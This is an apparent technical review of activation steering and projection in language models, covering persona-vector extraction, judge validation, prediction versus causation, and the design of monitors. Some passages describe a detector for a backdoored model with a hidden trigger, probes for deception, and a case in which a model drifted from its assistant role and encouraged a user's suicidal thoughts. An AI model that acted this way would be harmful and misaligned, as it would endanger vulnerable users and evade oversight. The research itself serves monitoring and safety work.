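# Activation Projections and Steering: Testing Prediction, Causation and Side Effects in Language Models

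## What projections and steering are, and three claims they are used to support

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector to its activations (the internal numbers it computes as it runs), without changing the prompt or the model's weights. Activation projection measures how far the activations already lie along that vector. Both methods rest on the empirical finding that many behaviours of language models, such as refusing a request, flattering the user or writing in a hostile tone, correspond at least roughly to directions in the space of activations.

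Researchers use projections to monitor a model for a behaviour, ideally before it starts writing, and steering to induce or suppress that behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' inner workings, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe steering as lightweight because it requires no retraining. They report that simple versions reliably change refusal, helpfulness and style, but warn that a direction taken from one model or one kind of prompt may fail on another.

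### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model takes in a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It outputs one more token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the sequence through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. At each layer, the model has one vector for each token, called an activation, which is usually thousands of numbers long.

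Leaving out a rescaling step, the activation at layer $\ell$ is a sum:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

The attention term brings in information from other tokens. The MLP term (multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on each token separately) transforms what is already there. Every layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. Steering adds a vector to this total, just as each layer does, and all later layers then compute from the altered total.

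The last prompt token is the final position the model processes before it writes its first output token. Attention in these models draws only on the current and earlier positions, so the activation there can carry information from the whole prompt. A projection at that position can therefore forecast the response, while a projection averaged over the response describes text the model has already written.

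### Extracting a trait direction

A trait direction is a vector in activation space associated with a behaviour. When the behaviour is a character trait, such as empathy or sycophancy, researchers call the direction a persona vector. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) extracted eight persona vectors from a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Most later papers use a similar procedure.

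The method starts with pairs of opposing system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation). For empathy, one prompt told the model to respond "with deep understanding", and the other told it to be detached and dismiss the person's emotional state. A second language model wrote five such pairs for each trait, plus 40 questions whose answers could reveal the trait, such as how to support a close friend who has just lost a job. Llama then answered every question under each of the ten prompts, producing 400 responses.

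A model told to be cold does not always answer coldly, so the next step is to filter the responses. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated each response from 0 to 100 for the trait. Karny and colleagues kept responses to the positive instructions if they scored above 50 and responses to the negative instructions if they scored below 50. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, also required a minimum score for coherence. Their partly trained models often produced neither the trait nor sensible English, and without the filter the two sets would hardly have differed in the trait. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, kept a pair of responses only if the positive one scored at least 50 and the negative one scored less than 50. Filtering by pairs has the small advantage that both sets contain the same questions.

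What remains is averaging and subtraction. For each response that survives, the researchers average the activations over its tokens at a given layer; then they average over responses, separately for the two sets, and subtract:

$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}$$

This is the mean difference. Features the two sets share, such as topics, grammar and the fact of answering a question, roughly cancel. The differences between the sets remain, and these may include more than the trait. If the empathetic answers are also longer and use "you" more often, the mean difference will partly reflect that too.

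The recipe leaves several choices open. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes the mean difference in three ways, using activations averaged over the prompt, averaged over the response, or taken from the last prompt token. The choice of layer also matters. Karny and colleagues tried every layer and chose layer 20, while Sun and Zhang used layer 20 of 28 in a different model, Qwen 2.5-7B. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extracted directions with half of their 40 questions and tested them with the other half. Besides taking mean differences, researchers also fit probes, which are directions or simple classifiers trained to read a property from activations. Some probes take the activations' covariance into account.

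### Trait scores and the judges behind them

The ratings in the filter are trait scores, which are numbers, usually from a judge model, for how strongly a response shows the trait. Researchers usually use the same kind of score later to measure whether steering worked, so the results depend heavily on the judge's accuracy.

The judge receives a description of the trait, a response and a scale, and outputs a number as the score. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the judge's 20 most likely output tokens and computes a sum weighted by their logits, the raw values from which the model's probabilities are calculated. This gives a finer score than a single output number.

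The first check on a judge model's scores is whether it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), three annotators and a judge model rated 100 pairs of responses against a checklist, and the annotators did not know which response in a pair came from a model with a persona. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.693, 0.596 and 0.700 between the judge and the three annotators, and 0.619 among the annotators. That is close to the best agreement a judge can reach on a subjective question. However, the personas in that experiment came from prompts, and the result may not hold for steered text, which can be strange in ways that prompted text is not.

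In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026), two human raters judged 120 responses, agreeing with each other 94.8% of the time and with the judge 78.55% of the time on average. The raters' correlations with the judge were 0.96 and 0.99 for a "Chinese" persona but 0.65 and 0.70 for a "frustrated" one. The paper cites the overall figure as grounds for confidence in the judge, but the lower correlations justify less confidence for frustration, since validation on one trait evidently doesn't carry over to another.

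The difficulty of the test also matters. Izawa and colleagues report that three people agreed with the judge on all ten pairs for their "passionate" persona. But each pair contrasted a response with a trait score above 80 with one between 10 and 30, so the result shows that the judge gets large differences right, not that it can detect the smaller ones that gradual steering produces, such as between a 55 and a 70. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by using its judge only to sort responses into three bins. Four annotators checked 100 of the responses and saw a clear pole of the trait in 79%.

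The second check is to score the responses with another judge model, preferably from another company. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared GPT-4.1-mini with human raters and then repeated the scoring with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Feng and colleagues also used human experts and outside judges. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, an audit of 53 traits, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) had two judges score steered responses from a third model, so that neither graded its own writing. Two language models can share a bias, so a second judge can supplement human raters but is a poor replacement for them.

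Even a judge model that agrees with people rates only text. Sun and Zhang had their model play economic games so that they could compare its choices with what it wrote. In one game, the model decides how much to pay another player in compensation for an earlier loss. As they steered more strongly towards altruism, the altruism score tripled, but the amount offered rose by only half. In a game about trusting someone after a betrayal, steering towards forgiveness raised the forgiveness score but made the choices *less* forgiving, as the responses dwelt on carefully rebuilding confidence and sent smaller sums. Sun and Zhang also point out that GPT-4.1-mini both rated the responses in the filter and graded the results. A direction built from what one judge rates as altruistic has an advantage when the same judge grades the results.

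### Projection and steering in numbers

Dividing the mean difference by its own length gives a direction $v$ of length 1. The projection of an activation $h$ is then the dot product

$$p = h \cdot v$$

and additive steering replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes away from the trait.

For example, in two dimensions, let $h = (3, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1 because $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$. The projection is $3 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2.6$. Steering with $\alpha = 2$ adds $(1.2, 1.6)$ to $h$ and gives $(4.2, 2.6)$, so the new projection is $4.2 \times 0.6 + 2.6 \times 0.8 = 4.6$. The increase is exactly $\alpha$, as it is for any unit-length direction, because $(h + \alpha v) \cdot v = h \cdot v + \alpha$. Since this follows from arithmetic alone, a rise in the projection at the point of steering is not evidence about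 the model.

Removal is the opposite operation. It deletes the component of $h$ along $v$ altogether:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

In the example this subtracts $2.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08)$ and leaves $(1.44, -1.08)$, whose projection is zero.

Papers measure steering strength in different units, so their coefficients can't be compared directly. Sun and Zhang steer with the raw mean difference, so a coefficient of 1 adds one whole mean difference, whatever its length. Moskvoretskii and colleagues multiply a unit-length direction by the typical length of an activation at that layer, so their coefficient is relative to that length. They do this because activation lengths change a great deal during training. A coefficient of 2 is within the range where Sun and Zhang did most of their analysis, but in Moskvoretskii and colleagues' units it would add a vector twice as long as a typical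 activation.

### Three claims

With a direction in hand, people make three claims about it and often run them together:

1. The projection predicts the behaviour.
2. Moving the activation along the direction can change the behaviour.
3. The model's ordinary behaviour, when nobody intervenes, depends on that direction.

Observation can settle the first claim. This involves running the model on many prompts, recording the projections, scoring the responses, and checking whether projections and scores are correlated. The other two claims require intervention, which means changing the activation and measuring the effect, because observational evidence alone does not show what an intervention would do. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference in the notation of causal inference. For refusal, an observational study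 tests whether $p(\text{refusal} \mid h)$ differs from $p(\text{refusal})$, or whether knowing the activation helps predict the outcome. An interventional study estimates $p(\text{refusal} \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$, the probability of refusal once the experimenter has set the activation to some value $\tilde{h}$.

The reason fits in a small diagram:

```
              ┌──>  projection on the trait direction
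   prompt  ───┤
              └──>  behaviour in the response
```

The prompt affects both the projection and the behaviour. An instruction to flatter may shift the activation along the sycophancy direction and also produce flattery through a separate pathway in the model. The projection and the behaviour are then correlated across prompts even though neither causes the other. Joshi and colleagues likewise argue that an activation can predict refusal accurately because earlier layers encode a different concept that drives both the activation and the refusal.

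In the worked example, suppose that the later layers respond only to the component of the activation along $w = (0.8, -0.6)$, which is at right angles to $v$. For $h = (3, 1)$ that component is 1.8. Suppose also that, in the prompts people actually write, activations far along $v$ are always far along $w$ as well. The projection on $v$ will then predict the behaviour perfectly. But steering to $(4.2, 2.6)$ leaves the component along $w$ at 1.8, and so does removing $v$, which gives $(1.44, -1.08)$. Only the first of the three claims is true in this case.

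Something similar happens in real models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models trained on images and text. In both, a probe at a central group of layers was informative. In one of them, Chameleon-7B, intervening along a single direction had a selective effect of 33.2 percentage points. In the other, BAGEL, the effect was −7.3 points, which the paper counts as null, and intervening on 16 dimensions at once did no better. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) treats confusing what can be read from activations with what the model uses as a general source of false positives in this field. It compares this mistake to a neuroimaging example in which careless analysis of a dead salmon's brain scan showed apparent activity.

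The first claim may still be enough for a monitor. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for a model that behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears in the prompt, such as the year 2024. The detector used the mean difference in activations between "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. Its AUROC (the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing) was above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues themselves explain the high score by saying that prompts with and without the trigger differ so much inside the model that many directions would have separated them.

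But to show that projections predict behaviour, a study has to measure the behaviour. Karny and colleagues tested their projections on synthetic system prompts that asked for a trait at a level from 1 to 5. The requested level accounted for between 73% and 90% of the variation in the projection for five traits, including empathy and toxicity, and for 34% for hallucination. The researchers did not score the chatbot's responses. They measured the upper arrow in the diagram, whereas the first claim is about whether the two right-hand ends are correlated.

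The second and third claims can also hold independently, because one concerns sufficiency and the other necessity. Barez and colleagues define a component as sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active, and as necessary if the behaviour disappears when the component is removed. Removing a direction tests necessity in this sense. Steering tests a weaker condition than their sufficiency, because the rest of the model keeps running. It shows whether an extra push along the direction is enough to produce the behaviour, given everything else the model is doing.

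Steering can produce a trait by pushing the projection to values it never reaches naturally. Suppose we change the example so that the later layers produce the trait whenever the projection on $v$ exceeds 4, but the projections of natural activations, those that occur without intervention, never exceed 3. Steering raises the projection from 2.6 to 4.6 and the trait appears. Yet when the unsteered model shows the trait, some other mechanism must produce it, and removing $v$ would make no difference. In Sun and Zhang's Dictator Game, the model divides $100 between itself and another player. Steering towards altruism raised the average gift from $15 to as much as $55, which supports the second claim. It leaves the third open, because the altruism direction may have contributed nothing to the original $15. Steering the other way did not reliably make the model stingier, and at strengths beyond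 −2 the gifts went up again, which Sun and Zhang read as a hint that selfishness may lie along a different direction.

If removing the direction eliminates the behaviour, that is evidence for the third claim, provided the removal did not damage anything else. Barez and colleagues caution that the model may have been using the direction even if the behaviour survives, because the same information can exist in several places and another pathway can produce the behaviour when the first is removed.

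## Testing whether a projection predicts the response before it is written

Prediction takes the least work to test of the three claims because it needs no intervention. But researchers can make a projection seem more predictive than it is if they choose the layer after seeing the results, or less predictive if they collect only one response per prompt.

### The protocol

A sound test follows a fixed order:

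1. On one set of prompts, compute the direction and choose the layer and token position. Then stop changing them.
2. On new prompts, run the model up to the last prompt token and record the projection there.
3. Let the model write several responses to each new prompt, with the sampling settings it will have in actual use.
4. Score every response for the trait, using a judge that has no access to the projections.
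5. Compare each prompt's projection with the average score of its responses, or with the share of them that show the trait.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 questions to extract each direction and 20 different ones to evaluate it. A researcher who also searches for the best layer needs a third set, usually called the validation set. *Persona Matters* avoids much of the search by using one layer for all traits, which may reduce accuracy somewhat but lowers the risk of choosing a layer that scored well by chance.

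Chat templates add several tokens after the user's text to end the user's turn and open the model's, so the last prompt token is usually not part of the user's message. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, tried every position in this suffix when predicting whether a model would solve maths and coding problems. For one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the best position on three of four datasets was four tokens before the end. Karny and colleagues read the projection much earlier, at the final token of the system prompt. Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, a reading there can't reflect the user's later question. At best, it can predict the chatbot's average behaviour across questions.

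The model may also have settled on an answer by the time the activation is read, even if that is before the first output token. In *Before the Choice*, a framework for studying what models represent about their options, Sion (2026) points out that "pre-output" means only that the response has not yet appeared. A monitor works equally well either way, but claiming that the model was still undecided would require separate evidence.

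### Why the layer has to come from other prompts

A model with 30 layers has 30 candidate projections, one per layer. Suppose none of them is related to the trait and the researcher has 100 test prompts. Each projection's correlation with the trait will then vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1. If the 30 correlations were independent, the largest would average about 0.2, and a researcher who reported only that layer would be reporting a correlation that arose by chance.

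Real layers are not independent, since each adds to the same running total, so searching over layers alone inflates the result by less than this. But most searches also cover token positions and probe settings, which adds more candidates. The search also inflates the result when the projection carries a real signal, because the winning layer's score is partly due to noise in those particular prompts.

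Lugoloobi and colleagues searched over every layer, the template positions and eight strengths of regularisation (a penalty that keeps a probe's weights small). They chose the best combination on validation problems, ran it once on the test problems, and published both scores. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 0.891 in validation to 0.846 in the test. On GSM8K, which consists of school word problems, the AUROC for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at medium reasoning effort fell from 0.921 to 0.629. Other scores barely changed, and a few rose slightly.

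Inflation does not explain all of such a gap, because small test sets are also noisy. The worst test AUROC was 0.286, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, for GPT-OSS-20B at high effort on the 2025 AIME, a US maths competition. The model solved 28 of the 30 problems, so the AUROC compares 28 successes with only two failures. Moving one failure from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change it by 0.5.

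Sion preregistered a probe and evaluated it once on a sealed test set. The probe was meant to identify, from the activations, which path a model had not chosen in a small symbolic environment. It got both members of a matched pair right in 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with 19.5% for a baseline given only the text and the chosen path. This is a single-author preprint on an unusual target, and a failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent. But a researcher who kept adjusting the probe on those pairs might well have found a version that appeared to work.

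### Why sampling noise limits the correlation

Language models usually draw each token at random from their predicted probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a sycophantic response on one run and a blunt one on the next. The projection at the last prompt token is the same on both runs, so it can predict at most how sycophantic the prompt's responses are on average. If the researcher measures that average badly, even a perfect predictor of it will get a mediocre score.

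Let $\sigma_b$ be the standard deviation of the true average scores between prompts and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation of scores between responses to the same prompt (taken as equal for all prompts). With $K$ responses per prompt, the highest correlation that a perfect predictor can expect is

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/K}}$$

Suppose that, on a 100-point trait score, the standard deviation is 15 points between prompts and 20 points between responses to the same prompt. With one response per prompt, the limit on the correlation is $\sqrt{225/625} = 0.60$. Averaging four responses per prompt raises it to 0.83, and averaging sixteen raises it to 0.95. An observed correlation of 0.5 would therefore be impressive with one response per prompt but ordinary with sixteen. Repeated responses also let researchers estimate $\sigma_w$, and therefore the limit.

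AUROC has a similar limit when each prompt's label comes from a single response. If half the prompts produce the behaviour 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, a detector that separates the two groups perfectly still reaches an AUROC of only 0.80, because some high-risk prompts happen not to produce the behaviour and some low-risk prompts do.

Greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token, removes the noise from sampling. But the result then describes a single response that users may rarely see, since most deployed models sample.

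Noise in the training labels matters less. In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) trained separate models to predict the average activation over an answer from the activations over the prompt. With 100,000 training prompts, going from 2 to 16 sampled answers per prompt raised the share of variation explained by their neural network from 84.7% to 87.0%, with most of the gain coming by the eighth answer. Adding new prompts helped more than sampling more answers to the old ones. So if the total number of training responses is limited, it is better to use many prompts with a few responses each. The test set still needs enough responses per prompt to keep the limit well above the correlation researchers hope to detect.

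### What correlation, AUROC and calibration measure

Pearson correlation measures how closely the projection and the trait score follow a straight line. Spearman correlation does the same after replacing both with their ranks, so it measures only whether prompts with higher projections tend to have higher scores. Spearman is the better fit for ranking prompts, such as when choosing which hundred a human should review first, because ranking doesn't require a straight-line relationship or a meaningful scale.

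AUROC applies when the outcome is yes or no, and it suits an alarm better. It measures how well the projection separates the two groups over all possible thresholds. But an alarm uses only one threshold, and for rare behaviours the AUROC can make the alarm look better than it is. If 100 of 10,000 prompts lead to a harmful response, an alarm that catches 80 of them and goes off on 10% of the harmless prompts produces 990 false positives, so about 93% of its warnings are wrong. An alarm with an AUROC of roughly 0.93 can perform this way. Anyone proposing an alarm should therefore also report the share of harmful cases it catches at a tolerable rate of false alarms, or the precision (the share of warnings that are right) at the base rate they expect. Alongside AUROC, He and Jiralerspong report the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes account of how rare the behaviour is.

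Forecasts are calibrated if they match the observed rates. Of the prompts that receive a forecast of 30%, about 30% of the responses should show the behaviour. Forecasting a rate requires calibration, and neither of the other measures tests it. If two prompts have true rates of 10% and 40%, forecasts of 60% and 90% rank them correctly but are both 50 percentage points too high. Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster that gives every prompt the overall average rate is perfectly calibrated but can't tell any two prompts apart.

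A raw projection isn't a probability at all. Karny and colleagues found that their projections had substantially different scales for different traits, even after they had normalised them by the length of the persona vector. A value of 2 can be high for one trait and unremarkable for another. A common remedy is Platt scaling, which fits two numbers $a$ and $b$ on validation data and converts a projection $p$ into a probability:

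$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ap + b)}}$$

With a positive $a$, this leaves the order of the prompts unchanged, so it can improve calibration without affecting Spearman or AUROC.

Two of He and Jiralerspong's models also forecast how much the answers to a prompt will vary, and the one that ranked prompts better was less well calibrated. On held-out prompts from real chats, its predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with the observed variance but were 1.53 times too large on average. The other model's predictions had a correlation of 0.69 and were 1.30 times too large on average.

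### Predicting success before generation

Lugoloobi and colleagues' study is the most complete application of this protocol so far, although it predicts task success rather than a character trait. They tested GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort, five Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (general, maths and coding versions) and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For each maths problem, they estimated a success rate from 50 responses with the Qwen-based models and 5 with GPT-OSS, which took more compute to run. They also recorded whether a single greedy answer was correct and whether the majority answer among five samples was correct.

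Their linear probe has no intercept, so its output depends only on the projection onto a fitted direction. They compared it with two baselines that don't use the model. One uses only the prompt's word count. The other, TF-IDF, represents a prompt by its word frequencies, giving more weight to words that are rare in the other prompts.

The clearest comparison comes from a set of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), with 2,975 in the test set. The Spearman correlations with the measured success rate were:

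| Predictor | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS, low effort | GPT-OSS, medium | GPT-OSS, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Word frequencies | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Prompt length | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The probe scores highest in every column. On the 5,000 test problems of MATH, it is also the best predictor of whether the majority answer will be right, with an AUROC of about 0.84 for both Qwen maths models, against 0.77 and 0.76 for word frequencies and 0.70 and 0.68 for length. But word frequencies alone achieve more than three quarters of the probe's improvement over chance, which is 0.5 on this measure. Some of the information the probe picks up is therefore just the type of problem. A study that compared trait projections only with chance would miss this.

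The AMC problems also have difficulty ratings based on how well students did on them. Probes predicted these human ratings with Spearman correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, better than they predicted the model's own success. But the probe for model success predicted which problems GPT-OSS would get wrong better than the human ratings did. So the activations carry information about what is hard for this model specifically, beyond what is hard for people.

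On the AMC problems, whether GPT-OSS succeeds is about as predictable as how often it succeeds. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that whether a model succeeds is much more predictable, because AUROCs above 0.7 seem higher than correlations of 0.4 to 0.6, but the two measures use different scales. Doubling an AUROC and subtracting 1 moves guessing from 0.5 to 0 and leaves a perfect ranking at 1. This turns the three GPT-OSS AUROCs into 0.59, 0.47 and 0.38, compared with Spearman correlations of 0.58, 0.50 and 0.40.

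They also report that greedy answers are easier to predict than majority answers, with an average AUROC of 0.84 against 0.76 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The average gives equal weight to MATH, GSM8K and the 30 AIME problems. On MATH, the scores are 0.837 and 0.838. Most of the difference comes from AIME, where the model solved two problems under greedy decoding.

The researchers used the predictions to build a router that sends each problem to the model with the highest value of $\hat{P} - \lambda c$, where $\hat{P}$ is the predicted chance of success, $c$ the model's cost and $\lambda$ the weight on cost. This rule compares probabilities between models, so the researchers calibrated them with Platt scaling. On MATH the router reached 92.1% accuracy for $12.56, while sending every problem to GPT-OSS at high effort gave 92.0% for $40. This result uses one value of $\lambda$ from a sweep, so someone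 who has to fix $\lambda$ in advance may save a little less.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a method closer to the one for persona vectors. They took the mean difference between activations on questions the model would get right and questions it would get wrong, then projected activations on new questions onto it. In models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, a direction from trivia questions predicted success on other kinds of factual questions better than the models' stated confidence did. According to Lugoloobi and colleagues, it was much weaker on maths, with an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.7 on GSM8K. The fitted probe did better there on several models, so a simple mean difference may not capture everything that activations could predict.

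### Response planning

Success is a single fact about a response. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, asked how much else about a whole answer they could predict from the prompt's activations. They chose six attributes that the first output token does not reveal:

- the length of the response and the number of reasoning steps;
- which animal appears in a story, and which option the model picks after explaining its reasoning;
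- whether a multiple-choice answer is correct, and whether the model's verdict on a factual statement matches the truth.

They tested four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families) and the base model each was built from, which had no training as an assistant. They generated one response to each prompt, using greedy decoding. They split the data 60:20:20 into training, validation and test sets and trained small neural networks with one hidden layer as probes.

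The probes predicted all six attributes above chance. For length and reasoning steps, their predictions correlated strongly with the real values in chat models and less strongly in base models. Accuracy fell but stayed above the baseline when probes trained on one dataset, such as GSM8K, were tested on another for the same task, such as MATH. In each model family, bigger models were more predictable. When Dong and colleagues asked the chat models to estimate the length of their own answers in tokens, the estimates were far less accurate than the probe's.

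Dong and colleagues call this planning, and by their definition any non-trivial prediction counts. Later work has upheld most of their findings about prediction but weakened the case for calling it planning.

*How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) reports that models encode their remaining output length linearly, so a linear probe can read it without a neural network.

Dong and colleagues suggested replacing the single greedy response with an average over, say, ten samples. In a much larger study, He and Jiralerspong sampled four answers to each of 500,000 chat prompts. They predicted the average activation over the entire answer, at layer 18 of Qwen3.5-9B, rather than a list of attributes. A linear map from the last prompt token explained 78% of the variation in that average across 3,000 held-out prompts. A neural network that used the activations of all the prompt's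 tokens explained 88%.

These percentages pool thousands of dimensions and probably reflect mostly large differences such as topic or language, so a trait direction could still be forecast badly. He and Jiralerspong therefore also trained probes for four groups of unwanted behaviours, including deception and the encouragement of self-harm, on the activations of real answers, then applied them to the forecast activations. In every group, probes applied to the neural network's forecasts predicted the behaviours better than probes trained directly on the prompt's activations, though some gains were small. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, supplied the labels, and the researchers did little to check them against human raters.

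One of their findings fits badly with the idea that the model plans its answer. They forecast Qwen3.5's answers from the activations of an older model, Qwen2.5, reading the same prompts. With 100,000 training prompts, this explained 81% of the variation, compared with 86% from Qwen3.5's own activations. Since Qwen2.5 was not going to write those answers, most of what the forecasts capture must be information about the answer that any competent model can work out from the prompt. Only a small remainder can be specific to the model that writes the answer.

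Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested planning more directly with rhyming couplets. A model read the first line of a couplet and had to write the second. If it plans the rhyme, the activation at the line break should already contain the final word, about eight tokens ahead. In the largest models of the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, a probe at the line break did predict the rhyme well. In ordinary text, a probe looking eight tokens ahead did no better than a baseline based on word frequency. (Exact words are a harder target than length or correctness, so this does not refute Dong and colleagues' results.)

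Ma and Rui then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, 63% of the completions switched to the other rhyme at the best layer. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost none did, because these models drew on the rhyme word in the first line while writing. The probes on these two models had found real information that the models did not use at that position. Dong and colleagues had left open whether the information a probe finds causally affects the response. For rhyme, Ma and Rui found that it did not in most of the models they tested.

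### The default-assistant direction

Chat models normally respond as a helpful assistant, but users can get them to play other characters. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that measures how far a model has moved from that default. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged the activations over each character's responses. They then subtracted the mean over all characters from the model's average activation in its default role. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, is a mean difference like any other trait direction. A high projection onto it means that the model is in its default role.

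To test whether the projection predicts later harm, Lu and colleagues built two-turn conversations. In the first turn, a system prompt assigned the model one of 275 characters, and the model answered one of ten harmless questions, which gave 2,750 openings. For the second turn, they tried 440 harmful requests after every opening, such as a question about carrying out a ransomware attack. A judge model labelled the replies.

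The projection in the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful replies in the second at 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model. This is a moderate relationship, accounting for 15% to 27% of the variation. A plausible reason it isn't stronger is that distance from the assistant doesn't indicate the direction in which the model has moved. For example, Lu and colleagues note that an angel and a demon lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives harmful replies more often. Sampling noise is an unlikely explanation, since each rate is an average over 440 replies.

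The relationship is also asymmetric. Openings near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful replies, while openings far from it led to anywhere from none to many. As a monitor, the projection would be more useful for identifying conversations that are probably safe than for flagging harmful ones.

Lu and colleagues predicted harm in the second reply from the projection averaged over the tokens of the first reply, which the model had already written, rather than from the projection at the last prompt token. The character prompt stayed in place for both turns, so it could have shifted the projection and produced the harm separately. The characters also appear to be the same 275 used to build the axis, although the harm labels were not used to build it. A stricter test would use new characters and measure the projection just before the second reply begins.

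The evidence on out-of-character replies that were not prompted by harmful requests comes mainly from case studies. In one, Llama 3.3 70B talked with a simulated user in emotional distress. Its projection fell as they talked, and it eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Such a case shows that a falling projection and a harmful reply can occur together, but not how often the projection falls without harm following.

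### Longer conversations and longer reasoning

The same paper shows why a reading from early in a conversation may not stay valid for long. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four subjects. The projection stayed close to the assistant end in coding and writing help. With all three models, it dropped steadily in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

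They then tried to predict each reply's projection from only the text of the user's latest message. Across 15,000 messages, the text explained between 53% and 77% of the variation. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its earlier position. If so, a projection at turn 2 does little to predict the projection at turn 12 unless the user keeps sending the same kind of message, and a monitor should measure the projection again at every turn. They did not directly measure how the correlation with harmful replies declines as the gap between turns grows.

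Reasoning models raise a similar problem within a single response. They may write thousands of tokens before they answer, and each sampled token is a chance to go another way. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that prediction gets worse as reasoning effort rises, because the average AUROC of the linear probe for GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. The individual test sets give a more mixed picture:

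| Test set | Problems | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |

The score does not decline on the largest set. It falls most steeply on AIME, where the last figure again depends on two failures. The AMC results are the best evidence that the effect is real, since the test set is large and the score falls at each step. But longer reasoning may not explain the whole fall on AMC. The model's accuracy there rose from 60% to 84%, and its few remaining failures may have been due more to chance. The Spearman correlations of the word-frequency and length baselines fell over the same range, which suggests that the target became harder to predict from anything in the prompt.

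Lugoloobi and colleagues also report that a small neural network recovers part of the loss on AIME, averaging 0.76 at high effort compared with 0.64 for the linear probe. On MATH and GSM8K the network did worse than the linear probe at high effort, and on AMC the two tied.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), reading the activations partway through the reasoning did not consistently improve prediction, even though less remained to be decided by then. The paper tested ten probes on a model that sometimes writes a particular marker in its output. Read just before the reasoning began, the best probe predicted the marker with a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks. That figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because both the probe and the position were the best of those tested, and on two benchmarks the confidence interval included chance. At the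 start of the reasoning, the same probe's median was 0.609. Further in, scores dropped to near chance on two benchmarks. On a third, BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, several probes reached about 0.70 late in the reasoning, and one reached 0.86 shortly after the response itself had begun.

Dong and colleagues saw a similar dip and recovery in models that don't reason at length. At evenly spaced points in the response, they probed for the choice of animal in a story and the correctness of a medical answer. Probe accuracy was high at the beginning, lower in the middle and high again towards the end. They interpret this as the model forming a rough plan, then attending to local wording, then returning to the plan. A simpler explanation for the final rise is that the text written by then reveals the answer. To distinguish these explanations, a study would need to run a baseline on the partial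 text at each point, as Lugoloobi and colleagues did for the prompt.

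## Checking that the projection does more than read the prompt

In the first section's diagram, the prompt affects both the projection and the behaviour. If half the test prompts tell the model to be sycophantic, projections and trait scores will be strongly correlated even if the projection shows only whether the prompt contained that instruction. This confound is a particular worry for persona vectors because researchers usually produce the trait by telling the model to display it.

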